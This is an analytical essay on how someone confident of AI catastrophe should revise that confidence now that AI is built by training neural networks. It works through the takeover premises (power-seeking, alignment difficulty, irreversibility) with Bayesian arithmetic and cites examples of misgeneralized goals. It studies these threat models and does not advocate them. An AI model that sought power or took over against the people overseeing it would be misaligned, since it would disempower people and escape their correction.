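# How confidence in AI catastrophe should change when the expected architecture changes

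## The arguments for catastrophe, the change of architecture, and the question it raises

Since the mid-2000s, a small group of researchers has argued that advanced artificial intelligence will probably be disastrous for humanity. The best known, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Nate Soares later led. Yudkowsky and Soares state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Catastrophe here means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control to AI, assuming somebody builds a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task.

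Part of the case for catastrophe dates from a time when its proponents expected programmers to design such a system by hand. Engineers instead arrived at today's AI by training large neural networks on data. This is a change of architecture, where "architecture" means the whole way people build and train an AI system and not only a network's layout, as engineers use the word. The change raises the question of how far, and in which direction, someone who was highly confident of catastrophe should have revised that confidence on learning how people really build AI. One can work on that question without settling whether trained networks are safer or more dangerous than designed agents.

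### Four abstract premises

Most versions of the argument rest on four premises, and none of them mentions a particular kind of machine.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the first one the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) defines it as the claim that intelligence and final goals (the things an agent pursues for their own sake) can vary independently, so a mind of almost any ability could have almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which an agent could use to count grains of sand or to cure disease. The thesis is only about which minds are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

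*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the thesis fails for language models, because a system that learns to mimic human argument picks up the values in the argument along with the knowledge. That may well be right about the goals such systems tend to have, but the thesis is about which goals are possible, so a tendency doesn't refute it. Such a tendency would still matter a good deal to an estimate of the risk, which depends on how common dangerous goals are, not just on whether they are possible.

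The second premise, instrumental convergence, is that gaining power helps with most goals. An agent that no longer runs can neither make paperclips nor cure cancer, and an agent with more resources can usually do more of either, so agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) thinks the argument for catastrophe needs far more than this. He separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He finds no adequate argument for the third. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

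Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches an intermediate conclusion. He formally models an agent that always picks the option with the best expected result according to its goals, assumes total ignorance of those goals, and asks whether the agent will tend to favour power. He finds some truth in the claim that it will, but in many situations nobody can rank the agent's options by power without first knowing its goals. The prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is the case people worry about with a superintelligence.

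The third premise, alignment difficulty, is that people will find it hard to give an AI the values they intend, or at least hard to be confident that they have before they release it. *IABIED Book Review*, a summary of the 2025 book, argues that this is partly because human values take up a tiny part of the space of possible goals and current methods of putting goals into an AI are imprecise.

The fourth premise is that nobody can correct a fatal first failure. Engineers ordinarily learn from accidents, but nobody could use the lessons of an accident that killed everyone or left the AI in charge. Collier's *More Was Possible* quotes the book on this point: "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." *MIRI's Approach*, an account of the institute's research programme, uses a 2002 experiment to argue that even thorough testing beforehand can miss a failure. Bird and Layzell used a genetic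 algorithm, which breeds and selects candidate designs, to produce an oscillating circuit. One of the solutions turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If the two researchers had tested their search on a simulated board that left out radio, they would have had no warning of this.

Together, the premises describe an agent whose goals nobody reliably chose, which has reason to take power and may be able to take it before anyone gets a second try. In Tarsney's version, the conclusion is only that people should not be *extremely* confident, before release, that a new agent lacks the undesirable tendency. That justifies worry, but near-certainty of catastrophe needs a much stronger argument. *IABIED Book Review* offers one by comparing the problem to a lottery. A person can be almost sure that a ticket will lose without knowing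 which number will win, because the chance of winning was tiny to begin with. The comparison holds only if people really are that unlikely to give an agent the goals they intend, and how likely they are to succeed depends at least partly on what they are building.

### From designed agents to trained networks

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a near-book-length work on the design features that a benevolent AI would need, with chapters on how to structure goal systems. Yudkowsky required the system to work out the friendly action in situations its programmers had never described, rather than follow a long list of rules, but the programmers would still design its goal system.

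*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), a MIRI chapter from a decade later, explicitly describes a machine whose goals take the form of a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each state of the world. The machine tries to make that value as high as possible. The chapter expressly sets aside the reinforcement learning agents of its day. The danger is that such a machine would follow its goals literally. The chapter's example is a "Golem Genie" of unlimited power that enforces exactly the moral principles someone gives it. Told to maximise pleasure, the genie would fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each looping through one blissful experience. A machine with the goal of minimising human suffering would painlessly kill all humans. Philosophers have not yet found a moral principle that would have good results if enforced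 this literally, so writing human values down looked very hard.

Developers today train an AI rather than writing down its goals in this way, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the process. They start from a neural network, layers of simple connected units whose connection strengths, or weights, determine its output. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples, including enormous amounts of human writing, and an algorithm, typically gradient descent, repeatedly shifts each weight a little in whichever direction reduces the network's error. In post-training, they train the network further on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning, rewarding or penalising outputs based on human preferences or on whether a piece of mathematics or code is correct. Any goals the finished system has were acquired during this training. Yudkowsky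 and Soares describe such systems as "grown, not crafted", and *Resources for Chapter 2*, the online supplement to that chapter of their book, contrasts modern AIs with traditional handcrafted software.

The premise about instilling values keeps its wording after this change, but it now describes a different difficulty. The fear about designed agents was that programmers would write down the wrong goal, whereas programmers training a network may reward exactly the behaviour they want and still get a system that pursues something else. *IABIED Book Review* gives the example of a 2022 experiment with a game called CoinRun, in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent kept running to the end and rarely got it.

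Meanwhile, the older fear has become somewhat less convincing. In a stock example, a machine told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, and its reply rejected the plan on moral grounds. A chat reply is weak evidence of how a much more capable agent would act, but it does show that programmers no longer have to specify that curing cancer excludes giving it to everyone. Having to specify such things was a large part of the original difficulty.

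### Credence, odds and Bayes' rule

Working out how much any of this should change someone's confidence takes a little arithmetic. A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, and near-certainty here means a credence of about 95% or more. Odds express a credence as a ratio, the credence that the claim is true divided by the credence that it is false. A credence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and 99% is odds of 99 to 1.

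Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence in the light of evidence, has a simple form in odds:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose a finding about trained networks is five times as probable if there will be no catastrophe as if there will be one. The likelihood ratio for catastrophe is then one fifth, and everyone who accepts that figure divides their odds of catastrophe by five.

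| Credence before | Odds before | Odds after | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 19.8 to 1 | about 95% |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 | about 79% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 | about 64% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 | about 17% |

The person who started at 99% drops four points and the person who started at 90% drops twenty-six, although both have responded to the same evidence in the same way. So a small drop from a very high estimate doesn't prove stubbornness, but it does show how strong a claim 99% was. Odds of 99 to 1 are eleven times odds of 9 to 1, and anyone who holds them should explain where the extra factor of eleven came from. Bringing 99% down to 50% would take evidence that is ninety-nine times more likely if catastrophe won't happen than if it will.

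### The dilemma

The evidence is the news that AI comes from training neural networks. Its likelihood ratio depends on how the person's earlier argument for catastrophe worked, and in the simplest version it could have worked in two ways.

If the case for catastrophe was an architecture-independent argument, one whose premises are equally probable whichever architecture people use, the estimate should not change. Suppose someone thought designed agents and trained networks were equally likely to come first, and put the probability of catastrophe at 90% under either. Learning that trained networks will come first leaves the estimate at 90%, because the news is equally probable whether or not catastrophe is coming (a likelihood ratio of 1). If the same person had put catastrophe at 98% with designed agents and 82% with trained networks, the overall estimate would still have been 90%, but the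 news would lower it to 82%.

MIRI has claimed something like this independence for its research. *MIRI's Approach* explains that the institute picked problems by asking what its researchers could not solve even if the challenge were far simpler. For example, even with a computer the size of Jupiter, nobody would know how to write a program whose only aim was to make as much diamond as possible. According to the post, solutions to such problems should help with later AI systems "regardless of their architecture". But this is a claim about which research will be useful, and a person could accept it while thinking catastrophe much more likely with one architecture than with another. Anyone who claims that the estimate itself is independent of architecture cannot count the opacity of neural networks as a further reason for alarm, or their fluency in human values as a reason for relief.

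If the confidence instead came from a concrete picture of the system, it should weaken when people no longer expect that system. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* describes reading Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* after absorbing much of its argument elsewhere, and finding that the book centred on a very specific machine. Bostrom imagined, for instance, that a programmer who wanted help from an advanced AI would specify a formal criterion of success, which the AI might then satisfy in some monstrous way. People now describe the code they want in ordinary language, and the AI mostly does what they mean. The essay concludes that many very high estimates of doom date from a time when the people who held them could barely conceive of a general intelligence that was *not* a utility maximiser, and that they should have lowered those estimates since. This is a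 plausible history of one community's beliefs, but it doesn't establish how far the estimates should fall, and the essay allows that trained networks could be dangerous in ways of their own.

Collier raised a version of this dilemma against Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025, though few people's views fall entirely on one side of it. Even Bostrom's 2012 paper is mixed. Alongside the orthogonality thesis, which would hold for any architecture, he says it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand grains, than one with human-like values. That is very plausible if somebody has to write the goal down, but much less clearly true if the system learns from human text.

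In a mixed case, the estimate moves part of the way. Suppose someone gives each of the four premises a probability of 99%, assuming the ones before it hold. The probability that all four hold is then about 96%. If the change of architecture lowers only the third premise, from 99% to 80%, the total falls to about 78%. The other three premises are as probable as before, but near-certainty is no longer justified unless other routes to catastrophe make up the difference.

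Working out how far a real estimate should move therefore takes several steps:

1. State what the estimate is conditional on, since "if anyone builds superintelligence" and "if anyone builds it with current methods" can call for different numbers.
2. Go through the premises and decide which of them depend on the architecture.
3. Check that the revision is one that probability theory permits, given what the person expected beforehand.
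4. Ask whether the person had considered the new architecture at all, because Bayes' rule in its ordinary form has nothing to work on when a possibility was missing from the list.
5. Where a detailed picture of the system has failed, decide how far to retreat from it, and in which direction.

The estimates that Yudkowsky and Soares published before and after deep learning are the obvious case to try these steps on. People with estimates about today's networks can also take the steps in advance, since they may have to revise those estimates when the architecture changes again.

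## First step: state what the estimate is conditional on

People who discuss AI catastrophe often give a single number for "p(doom)", slang for the probability of doom. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, complains that the term has too many meanings. It can mean the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, within eighty to two hundred years, or soon after somebody builds either superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). A change of architecture affects some of these probabilities much more than others, so anyone revising an estimate has to know which one it refers to.

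### Four quantities under one name

Four of the meanings matter here. C stands for catastrophe, S for somebody building superintelligence, and A for a particular architecture. The vertical bar means "given".

- **Catastrophe at all**, P(C), is the probability that AI ever causes a catastrophe.
- **Catastrophe by a date**, such as P(C by 2050), counts only catastrophes before that date.
- **Catastrophe given superintelligence**, P(C | S), takes it for granted that somebody builds one.
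- **Catastrophe given superintelligence built in a particular way**, P(C | S, A), takes the architecture for granted too.

If only a superintelligence could cause the catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe, P(C), is the probability that somebody builds superintelligence, P(S), multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if they do, P(C | S). The same method works for estimating the probability of catastrophe by a given date, with P(S) as the probability that somebody builds superintelligence in time.

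Suppose someone sees a 90% chance of catastrophe if superintelligence is built, no matter when. They also see a 30% chance that somebody builds it by 2050 and an 80% chance that somebody ever does. If catastrophe would follow quickly, their estimate is 27% for catastrophe by 2050 and 72% for catastrophe at any time. Impressive AI results then persuade them to raise the chances of superintelligence to 70% by 2050 and 90% ever, so their estimates of catastrophe rise to 63% and 81%. They sound much more alarmed, but their estimate of catastrophe given superintelligence is still 90%.

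Published estimates need the same care. In a 2021 report, Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, multiplied six probabilities, which *AI probability trees* lists. He gave a 65% chance that by 2070 people would be able to build an AI that outperforms the best humans at advanced tasks, plans, and has an accurate model of the world. The other five were:

- 80% that people would have incentives to build such systems
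- 40% that aligned ones would be much harder to build than ones that only seem aligned
- 65% that some misaligned systems would do a trillion dollars of damage
- 40% that they would go on to disempower humanity permanently
- 95% that this would be an existential catastrophe

The product, about 5%, is the estimated probability of catastrophe by a particular date. Assuming the 65% premise is true raises the estimate to about 8%, and also assuming the incentives premise is true raises it to about 10%. Carlsmith raised his overall figure to more than 10% a year later, according to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*.

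In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) used a shorter version of the argument and assigned 85% to the timing premise and 95% to each of two others. Multiplying these gives a probability of catastrophe of about 77% by 2070, or about 90% if the timing premise is granted. His 77% is about fifteen times Carlsmith's 5%, but their disagreement about timing accounts for a factor of only 1.3.

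Soares's 90% assumes that the technology arrives by 2070, so it is not quite his estimate given superintelligence, P(C | S). He wrote that most of humanity's chance of survival came from the possibility that "we have more time than I expect", and that he would give much better odds if AGI came later. News about timing therefore also changes P(C | S), except for people who think a later superintelligence would be no safer. Suppose someone puts catastrophe at 90% if superintelligence comes early and 50% if it comes late. If they think early and late are equally likely, their overall estimate is 70%. News that makes early arrival 90% likely raises it to 86%.

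The effect of a delay also depends on what is being estimated. Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, settled on a p(doom) of 20% before he considered an international pause in AI development realistic. He now gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause in time, and notes that he should perhaps lower his estimate to 12%. He stays at about 20%, partly because he thinks a pause is more likely in worlds where things would have gone well anyway, and partly because a pause would mostly postpone the danger and "p(doom) calculations don't give points for delay". That is right for the probability that catastrophe ever happens, but the probability of catastrophe by 2050 should fall if a pause is likely to last past 2050.

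The last of the four quantities is easy to mistake for the one before it. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers any superintelligence, but their announcement of the book limited the claim to one built "using anything remotely like current techniques". A person could accept the narrower claim and hold any view about other techniques.

*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* recommends giving one probability of doom if superintelligence is built soon with present techniques, and another for doom all things considered. One commenter objects that developers will have moved on to other techniques by the time they build superintelligence, so the first number may greatly overstate the risk. The commenter adds that people will quote it as a forecast anyway, which is a good reason to repeat the condition whenever the number is repeated. One of Yudkowsky's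 complaints about p(doom) is that an estimate should depend on what people do about the problem, so he would add that as another condition.

### Barnett and Baker on what deep learning changed

In 2025 Matthew Barnett and Garrett Baker argued on the forum LessWrong about whether deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was why some people were so confident of catastrophe. They were commenting on Gross (2025), *AI Doomerism in 1879*, which reprints a chapter by the novelist George Eliot. Its narrator imagines machines that repair and reproduce themselves and eventually displace humanity. Barnett argued that if the main reasons for thinking doom *probable* were already available in the nineteenth century, the technical details of deep learning could not be what people really disagree about.

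Barnett imagined someone who reaches a 5% estimate of catastrophe by abstract reasoning, then raises it to 95% after seeing deep learning. Deep learning would clearly be the main source of that person's concern, but it would not be for someone who was at 95% all along. He thought MIRI's position was broadly like the first case, though less extreme, and cited the phrase about current techniques in the book's announcement.

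Baker replied that the probability of doom and the probability of doom *given that AGI comes soon* are different, and that people can have quite different reasons for each. He said MIRI's writers had reasoned from first principles to a high probability of doom given early AGI, and that deep learning mostly raised the probability that AGI would come early. As evidence, he searched Arbital, a website with many of Yudkowsky's older explanations, and found two results for "deep learning" and five pages of results for "utility function".

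Barnett was not persuaded, writing that it had always been reasonable to expect AGI eventually, so the passage of time alone should not make anyone more pessimistic. People who say short timelines make them pessimistic probably mean that they now expect AGI to be built by a riskier method.

Baker's explanation works for an estimate with a date, and it can even reproduce Barnett's numbers. Someone might think catastrophe is 97% likely if superintelligence arrives early. If their probability of early superintelligence rises from 5% to 98%, their estimate of catastrophe by that date rises from about 5% to about 95%, even if they have learned nothing alarming about neural networks.

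An earlier expected arrival does much less to explain a higher probability that catastrophe ever happens. Someone who already thought superintelligence almost inevitable in the long run cannot become much more pessimistic just by expecting it sooner, unless they also think early arrival is more dangerous. Barnett's example has no date, so his answer is a good one for that example. But it doesn't address the possibility that early arrival is more dangerous whatever the method, because people would have less time to prepare. Soares gives better odds for a later AGI, which fits this explanation, although he might also have expected a later AGI to come from a different method.

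Neither commenter's evidence settles what happened historically. Yudkowsky and Soares may have limited their claim to current techniques because they think other techniques are safer, or just because current techniques are the ones companies use. Baker's search shows what the older explanations were about, but not how confident they made anyone. It could even count against him, because if "utility function" referred to a component that programmers would write, the old confidence did depend on an architecture. Better evidence would be the same people's estimates, from before and after deep learning, of the probability of catastrophe given superintelligence.

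Barnett later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), which treats Yudkowsky and Soares's case as a theory about deep learning and objects that the theory makes no testable predictions about AIs that exist before superintelligence. Asking for such predictions is reasonable when an estimate is about trained networks in particular, but someone whose estimate covers every architecture has to defend the abstract premises instead.

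### The overall estimate as a weighted average

The estimate given superintelligence is an average of the estimates for each architecture:

*P(C | S) = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ*

Each *c* is the conditional estimate for one architecture. Each weight *w* is the probability that a superintelligence, if anyone builds one, will have that architecture, so the weights add up to 1. The following example uses an invented forecaster from the time when people expected designed agents.

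| Architecture | Weight | Catastrophe if people build it this way | Weight × estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by hand | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.582 |
| Bred by artificial evolution | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| Trained neural network | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.070 |
| Overall | 1.0 | | 0.937 |

The forecaster is about 94% sure of catastrophe. If they learn that superintelligence will be a trained network, and nothing else, their estimate should become 70%, the figure they already held for that case. This change is consistent with Bayes' rule, although it may look like backing down to anyone who heard only the two overall figures. A critic who thinks the 94% was a mistake has to find fault with one of the probabilities assigned to the architectures or one of the conditional estimates of catastrophe.

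The estimate falls so far because nearly half of the forecaster's hope came from an architecture they thought unlikely. They gave humanity a 6.3% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and 3 points of that came from trained networks, to which they gave only a 10% probability.

Real news is usually less decisive. Today's AIs are trained networks, but a superintelligence might not be. If the news changes the three weights to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, the forecaster should lower the estimate to about 73%.

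These weights can cause more disagreement than the conditional estimates do. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, is baffled that so many researchers put doom at 50% or less. His short explanation is that they expect large language models to develop into superintelligence and he doesn't. He expects a different kind of learning algorithm, more like the human brain's, and thinks it would be much harder to align.

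Suppose two people agree that catastrophe is 30% likely if superintelligence is a language model and 90% likely if it is brain-like. One thinks there is a 90% chance it will be a language model and a 10% chance it will be brain-like, so their overall estimate is 36%. The other reverses those odds and gets 84%. Arguing about how language models behave would not bring them closer, because they already agree on the risk from each architecture and differ only on which one to expect.

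Byrnes finds that many researchers who focus on language models agree, if asked, that AI algorithms might change before superintelligence, but answer every other question as if they won't. In effect, they give their estimate for one architecture as their estimate for superintelligence in general.

### What near-certainty implies about an unlikely architecture

Often only the overall figure is available. Someone may have said years ago that they were 95% sure of catastrophe, without giving a separate number for neural networks. Because the overall figure is a weighted average, it still limits what that number could have been.

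Let *p* be the overall estimate, *w* the weight of the architecture in question, *c* the estimate for it, and *r* the average estimate across all the others. Then

*p = wc + (1 − w)r*

Since *r* is a probability, it is at most 1, so *p* is at most *wc* + (1 − *w*). Rearranging gives

*c ≥ 1 − (1 − p)/w*

Someone whose overall estimate of catastrophe is *p* gives survival a probability of 1 − *p*. If all of that probability comes from scenarios with the one architecture, dividing it by that architecture's weight gives the highest chance of survival the person could have assigned to those scenarios.

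At *p* = 0.95 and *w* = 0.1, the conditional estimate must be at least 0.5. At *p* = 0.99 and *w* = 0.01, the formula gives a minimum of zero, so it does not constrain the conditional estimate. The table gives the lowest possible conditional estimate for several combinations of *p* and *w*.

| Overall estimate | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
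| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | none | none | none |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | none | none |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | none |

So near-certainty overall implies little about an architecture the person once thought improbable. Someone who was at 95% and gave neural networks a weight of 0.1 can drop as low as 50% on learning that superintelligence will be a neural network. If they drop to 40%, they must have learned something else as well, or their earlier numbers were inconsistent. Someone who gave neural networks a weight of 0.5 cannot go below 90% on that news alone.

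By the same arithmetic, a person who stays at 95% can't justify that estimate with their old overall figure, which was compatible with anything from 50% to 100% for neural networks. The estimate may still be right, but they need an argument about neural networks, or one that works for every architecture.

The floor rests on the extreme assumption that the person was certain of catastrophe with every other architecture. If the person at 95% had averaged 97% for the others, their estimate for neural networks would have to be 77%. When the weight on neural networks is very small, the result is extremely sensitive to the average for the other architectures. If someone at 99% overall gave neural networks a weight of 0.01, an average of 99% for the others would imply 99% for neural networks, but an average of 99.5% would imply only about 50%. Hardly anyone can tell 99% from 99.5% by introspection,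 so there is almost no hope of working out afterwards what such a person thought about neural networks.

Optimists have the opposite problem. An overall estimate of 5% is compatible with a conditional estimate as high as 50% for an architecture with a weight of 0.1, so the low overall figure offers little reassurance if that architecture is the one that gets built. If an architecture had no weight because nobody had thought of it, there is no earlier conditional estimate to recover.

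## Which premises depend on the architecture

An old overall estimate is of little use for judging any one architecture, so it is more useful to examine the argument behind it. An argument can depend on the architecture without mentioning it, which makes it easy to claim that the argument holds for any architecture.

### A test for independence

Let Q be a complete statement of which premises are true and which are false. As before, C stands for catastrophe, S for somebody building superintelligence and A for the architecture. The estimate is independent of architecture if two equations hold for every A and every Q:

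- *P(C | S, Q, A) = P(C | S, Q)*. Once a person knows which premises are true, learning the architecture changes nothing.
- *P(Q | S, A) = P(Q | S)*. The premises are equally probable under each architecture.

If both hold, P(C | S, A) equals P(C | S), and news about the architecture leaves the estimate where it was.

Either equation can fail while the other holds. For example, suppose that when an AI's goals differ from the ones its developers intended, catastrophe follows 95% of the time with any architecture. If the premise that the goals will differ is 90% probable for designed agents and 50% probable for trained networks, the risk from this source is about 86% for designed agents and 48% for trained networks.

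Now suppose instead that the premise is 90% probable for both. A designed agent with the wrong goals pursues them literally and causes a catastrophe 95% of the time. A trained network with the wrong goals has also picked up some decency from human writing, and causes one 60% of the time. The risk is then 86% for designed agents and 54% for networks. This dependence is easy to miss because the wording and probability of the premise stay the same.

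The probability that all the premises are true together also has to stay the same under the new architecture. If two premises each have a probability of 90%, the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on how they are correlated, and a new architecture could change that correlation.

Some people present the case for catastrophe as a deductive proof. If the premises entail catastrophe, the architecture can't matter when all of them are true, but it can matter when one is false. Suppose the premises are jointly 70% probable under every architecture. The probability of catastrophe is then at least 70%, whatever the architecture. Someone whose estimate is 95% gets the other 25 points from scenarios where at least one premise is false, and those points may well depend on the architecture.

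An estimate can also stay the same when the argument fails the test. If one premise's probability falls from 90% to 60% while another's rises from 60% to 90%, their product stays at 54%, but the reasons for the estimate have changed.

### What the premises take for granted

The orthogonality thesis is the premise most clearly independent of the architecture. It is only a claim about which minds are possible, so learning which kind engineers will build should not change our confidence in it.

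Instrumental convergence depends partly on the architecture. Power is useful for most goals whatever the machine, but only an AI that plans towards long-term goals has a reason to seek it. In his replies to Soares's comments on his report, Carlsmith gave some probability to powerful AI being "sphexish", a term named after a wasp whose clever-looking behaviour is a fixed routine. Such an AI would plan too narrowly to pursue power in general. He pointed out that squirrels hide nuts for the winter but don't take other steps that might help them survive it.

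Soares thought that work like designing a protein factory requires planning. Suppose developers try to get such a design by training a network to predict where each atom in a protein sits. The network will spend nearly all its effort on atoms deep inside large enzymes, although only a few atoms at the binding site matter to the design. To produce a design that works, an AI has to direct its thinking at the consequences that matter, which Soares called planning in pursuit of an objective.

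Soares has the stronger argument about the *ability* to plan, at least for an estimate that assumes superintelligence. An AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task can plan, however it was built. But its training could make a large difference to whether it uses that ability for long-term goals of its own.

The four premises also rest on the assumption that a superintelligence could defeat humanity if it tried. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) describes a closely related claim, that AI able to do science and engineering can quickly outperform humans, as "disjunctive" because any one of many possible advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. A disjunctive premise is fairly robust to a change of architecture, since losing one possible advantage leaves the others. If an AI has three independent 70% chances of gaining a sufficient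 advantage, the probability that it gains at least one is about 97%. With only two such chances, the probability is still 91%.

Some of the reasons on MIRI's list come from current machine learning. One is that training a capable system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever has enough to train one can probably run many copies. Others apply much more widely, such as the fact that software scales with more computing power.

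In a 2025 comment, Clara Collier doubted that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. She thought AIs might exceed human experts across a huge range of ability and still be unable to take over alone, partly because biological engineering may need slow experiments that no amount of intelligence can replace. Her doubt is about laboratory work and how people would respond, so it applies to both designed agents and trained networks. A premise can therefore be quite uncertain even if it is largely independent of architecture, meaning that our estimate of it should change little when the expected architecture changes.

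Alignment difficulty depends on the architecture more than any other premise does, and Yudkowsky's description of the problem has changed. Max Harms of MIRI quotes him in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). The older worry was an AI that cares about love, happiness, novelty and most other things people value but leaves out, say, music and freedom. Yudkowsky now thinks the technology is too crude to produce an AI that close to human values. He expects developers to get parts of the AI's goals roughly right for situations like those in training, but he expects the outcome the AI likes best in other situations to be very far from what they had hoped.

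Yudkowsky thinks alignment is at least as hard with trained networks as with hand-written programs. Someone who gives more weight to how much these networks learn from human writing could conclude that it is easier. Both judgements are specific to trained networks, so nobody can carry over a probability they assigned to a near miss by a programmer.

The last premise, that nobody can correct a fatal first failure, combines two claims. The first, that a successful takeover is irreversible, is true for any architecture. Harms compares the situation to having one chance to deflect an asteroid that was detected late. People may have plenty of relevant experience with spacecraft, but if they miss, everyone dies.

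The other claim, that experience with weaker AIs won't be enough to get the first dangerous one right, depends heavily on how much the weaker systems resemble the dangerous one. If a superintelligence is a larger network trained in the usual way, lessons from weaker systems are more likely to carry over than if it is a new design. Carlsmith told Soares that he expected, by default, years of work with systems advanced enough to provide relevant data about the real problem.

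### Why the high number depends on the dependent premises

The premises and parts of premises that don't depend on the architecture are mostly those that show catastrophe is possible. A mind could have almost any goal, power would help it achieve that goal, and a takeover would be permanent. Even if all of this were certain, catastrophe could still be unlikely, because it also depends on what goals people will give an AI and how much they will have learned by then. To show that catastrophe is probable, the argument also needs alignment to be hard in practice and preparation to fall short, and those claims do depend on the architecture.

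A small chain of premises shows the effect. Suppose catastrophe requires three things, with each probability assuming that the earlier ones hold:

- The AI has long-term goals for which power would be useful: 0.95.
- It is capable of a permanent takeover: 0.90.
- Its developers have failed to give it acceptable goals: 0.95.

For simplicity, the first two probabilities are the same for every architecture. The product is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.81. If the person then learns that superintelligence will be a trained network, and thinks failure is less likely in that case, the last probability might fall to 0.60. That would lower the product to about 0.51, and the odds from more than four to one to roughly even.

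Lowering the probability of one premise from 0.95 to 0.60 cuts the product by a little over a third, whatever the other two numbers are. However many secure premises a person can list, certainty about all of them would only bring the estimate up to 60%.

This also explains why people who share the framework can disagree so much. Carlsmith guessed that he gave more weight than Soares to the hopeful possibility on many points, including how hard alignment is and how competently people will respond. Soares assigned probabilities above 90% to many premises about which Carlsmith had substantial doubt, and Carlsmith noted that these differences add up.

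### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky rejects this way of estimating a risk and calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. A person lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a misleadingly small number. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

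Yudkowsky's statement of the fallacy, which *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* reproduces, begins with the failure to use conditional probabilities. Someone estimating Trump's chances at the fifth stage has to assume he has already won the first four, which would make him clearly a stronger candidate than Silver had thought. According to Arbital, even people who know this rarely adjust far enough. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome, and a sceptic can always add more stages.

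Soares raised this objection to Carlsmith's report, arguing that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain at each of *n* stages will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two. Soares's own quick estimate for a three-stage version of the argument was 77%. For the six-stage version he chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. That is eight points lower, even though he had warned about this effect and guessed beforehand that his total would fall.

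Carlsmith replied that some claims really are conjunctive. For example, estimating the chance of being struck by lightning during a shark attack, just after winning the lottery, requires multiplying probabilities. He thought the skill was in dividing an argument where it naturally divides. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a later version of his report, he conceded that his premises give only a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, since one could happen even if some of them are false. But he told Soares that he could think of few such scenarios, mainly ones where developers build dangerous systems without strong incentives to, or where alignment is easy and people still get it wrong.

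The objection is a strong one against low estimates, but it has less effect on a revision, and that effect differs between the two main errors. Suppose the person in the three-premise example underestimated the correlations. If alignment fails even for a network that learned from a huge amount of human writing, the world is worse than they thought, and they should perhaps raise their probabilities for the other two premises. But raising both to 100% only brings the total to 60%, so no correlation can restore near-certainty through this chain of premises.

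Other routes to catastrophe could restore the confidence lost when the expected architecture changes. The next table adds these routes to the example, assuming each is equally likely to lead to catastrophe under both architectures.

| Chance of catastrophe if the chain fails | Estimate with the last premise at 0.95 | Estimate with the last premise at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81% | 51% |
| 30% | 87% | 66% |
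| 60% | 92% | 81% |
| 90% | 98% | 95% |

To be near-certain after the change, the person must think that catastrophe is about 90% likely even if the chain fails, which includes cases where developers gave the AI acceptable goals. Almost all of their confidence would then depend on other routes to catastrophe, which they would have to describe and put through the same test.

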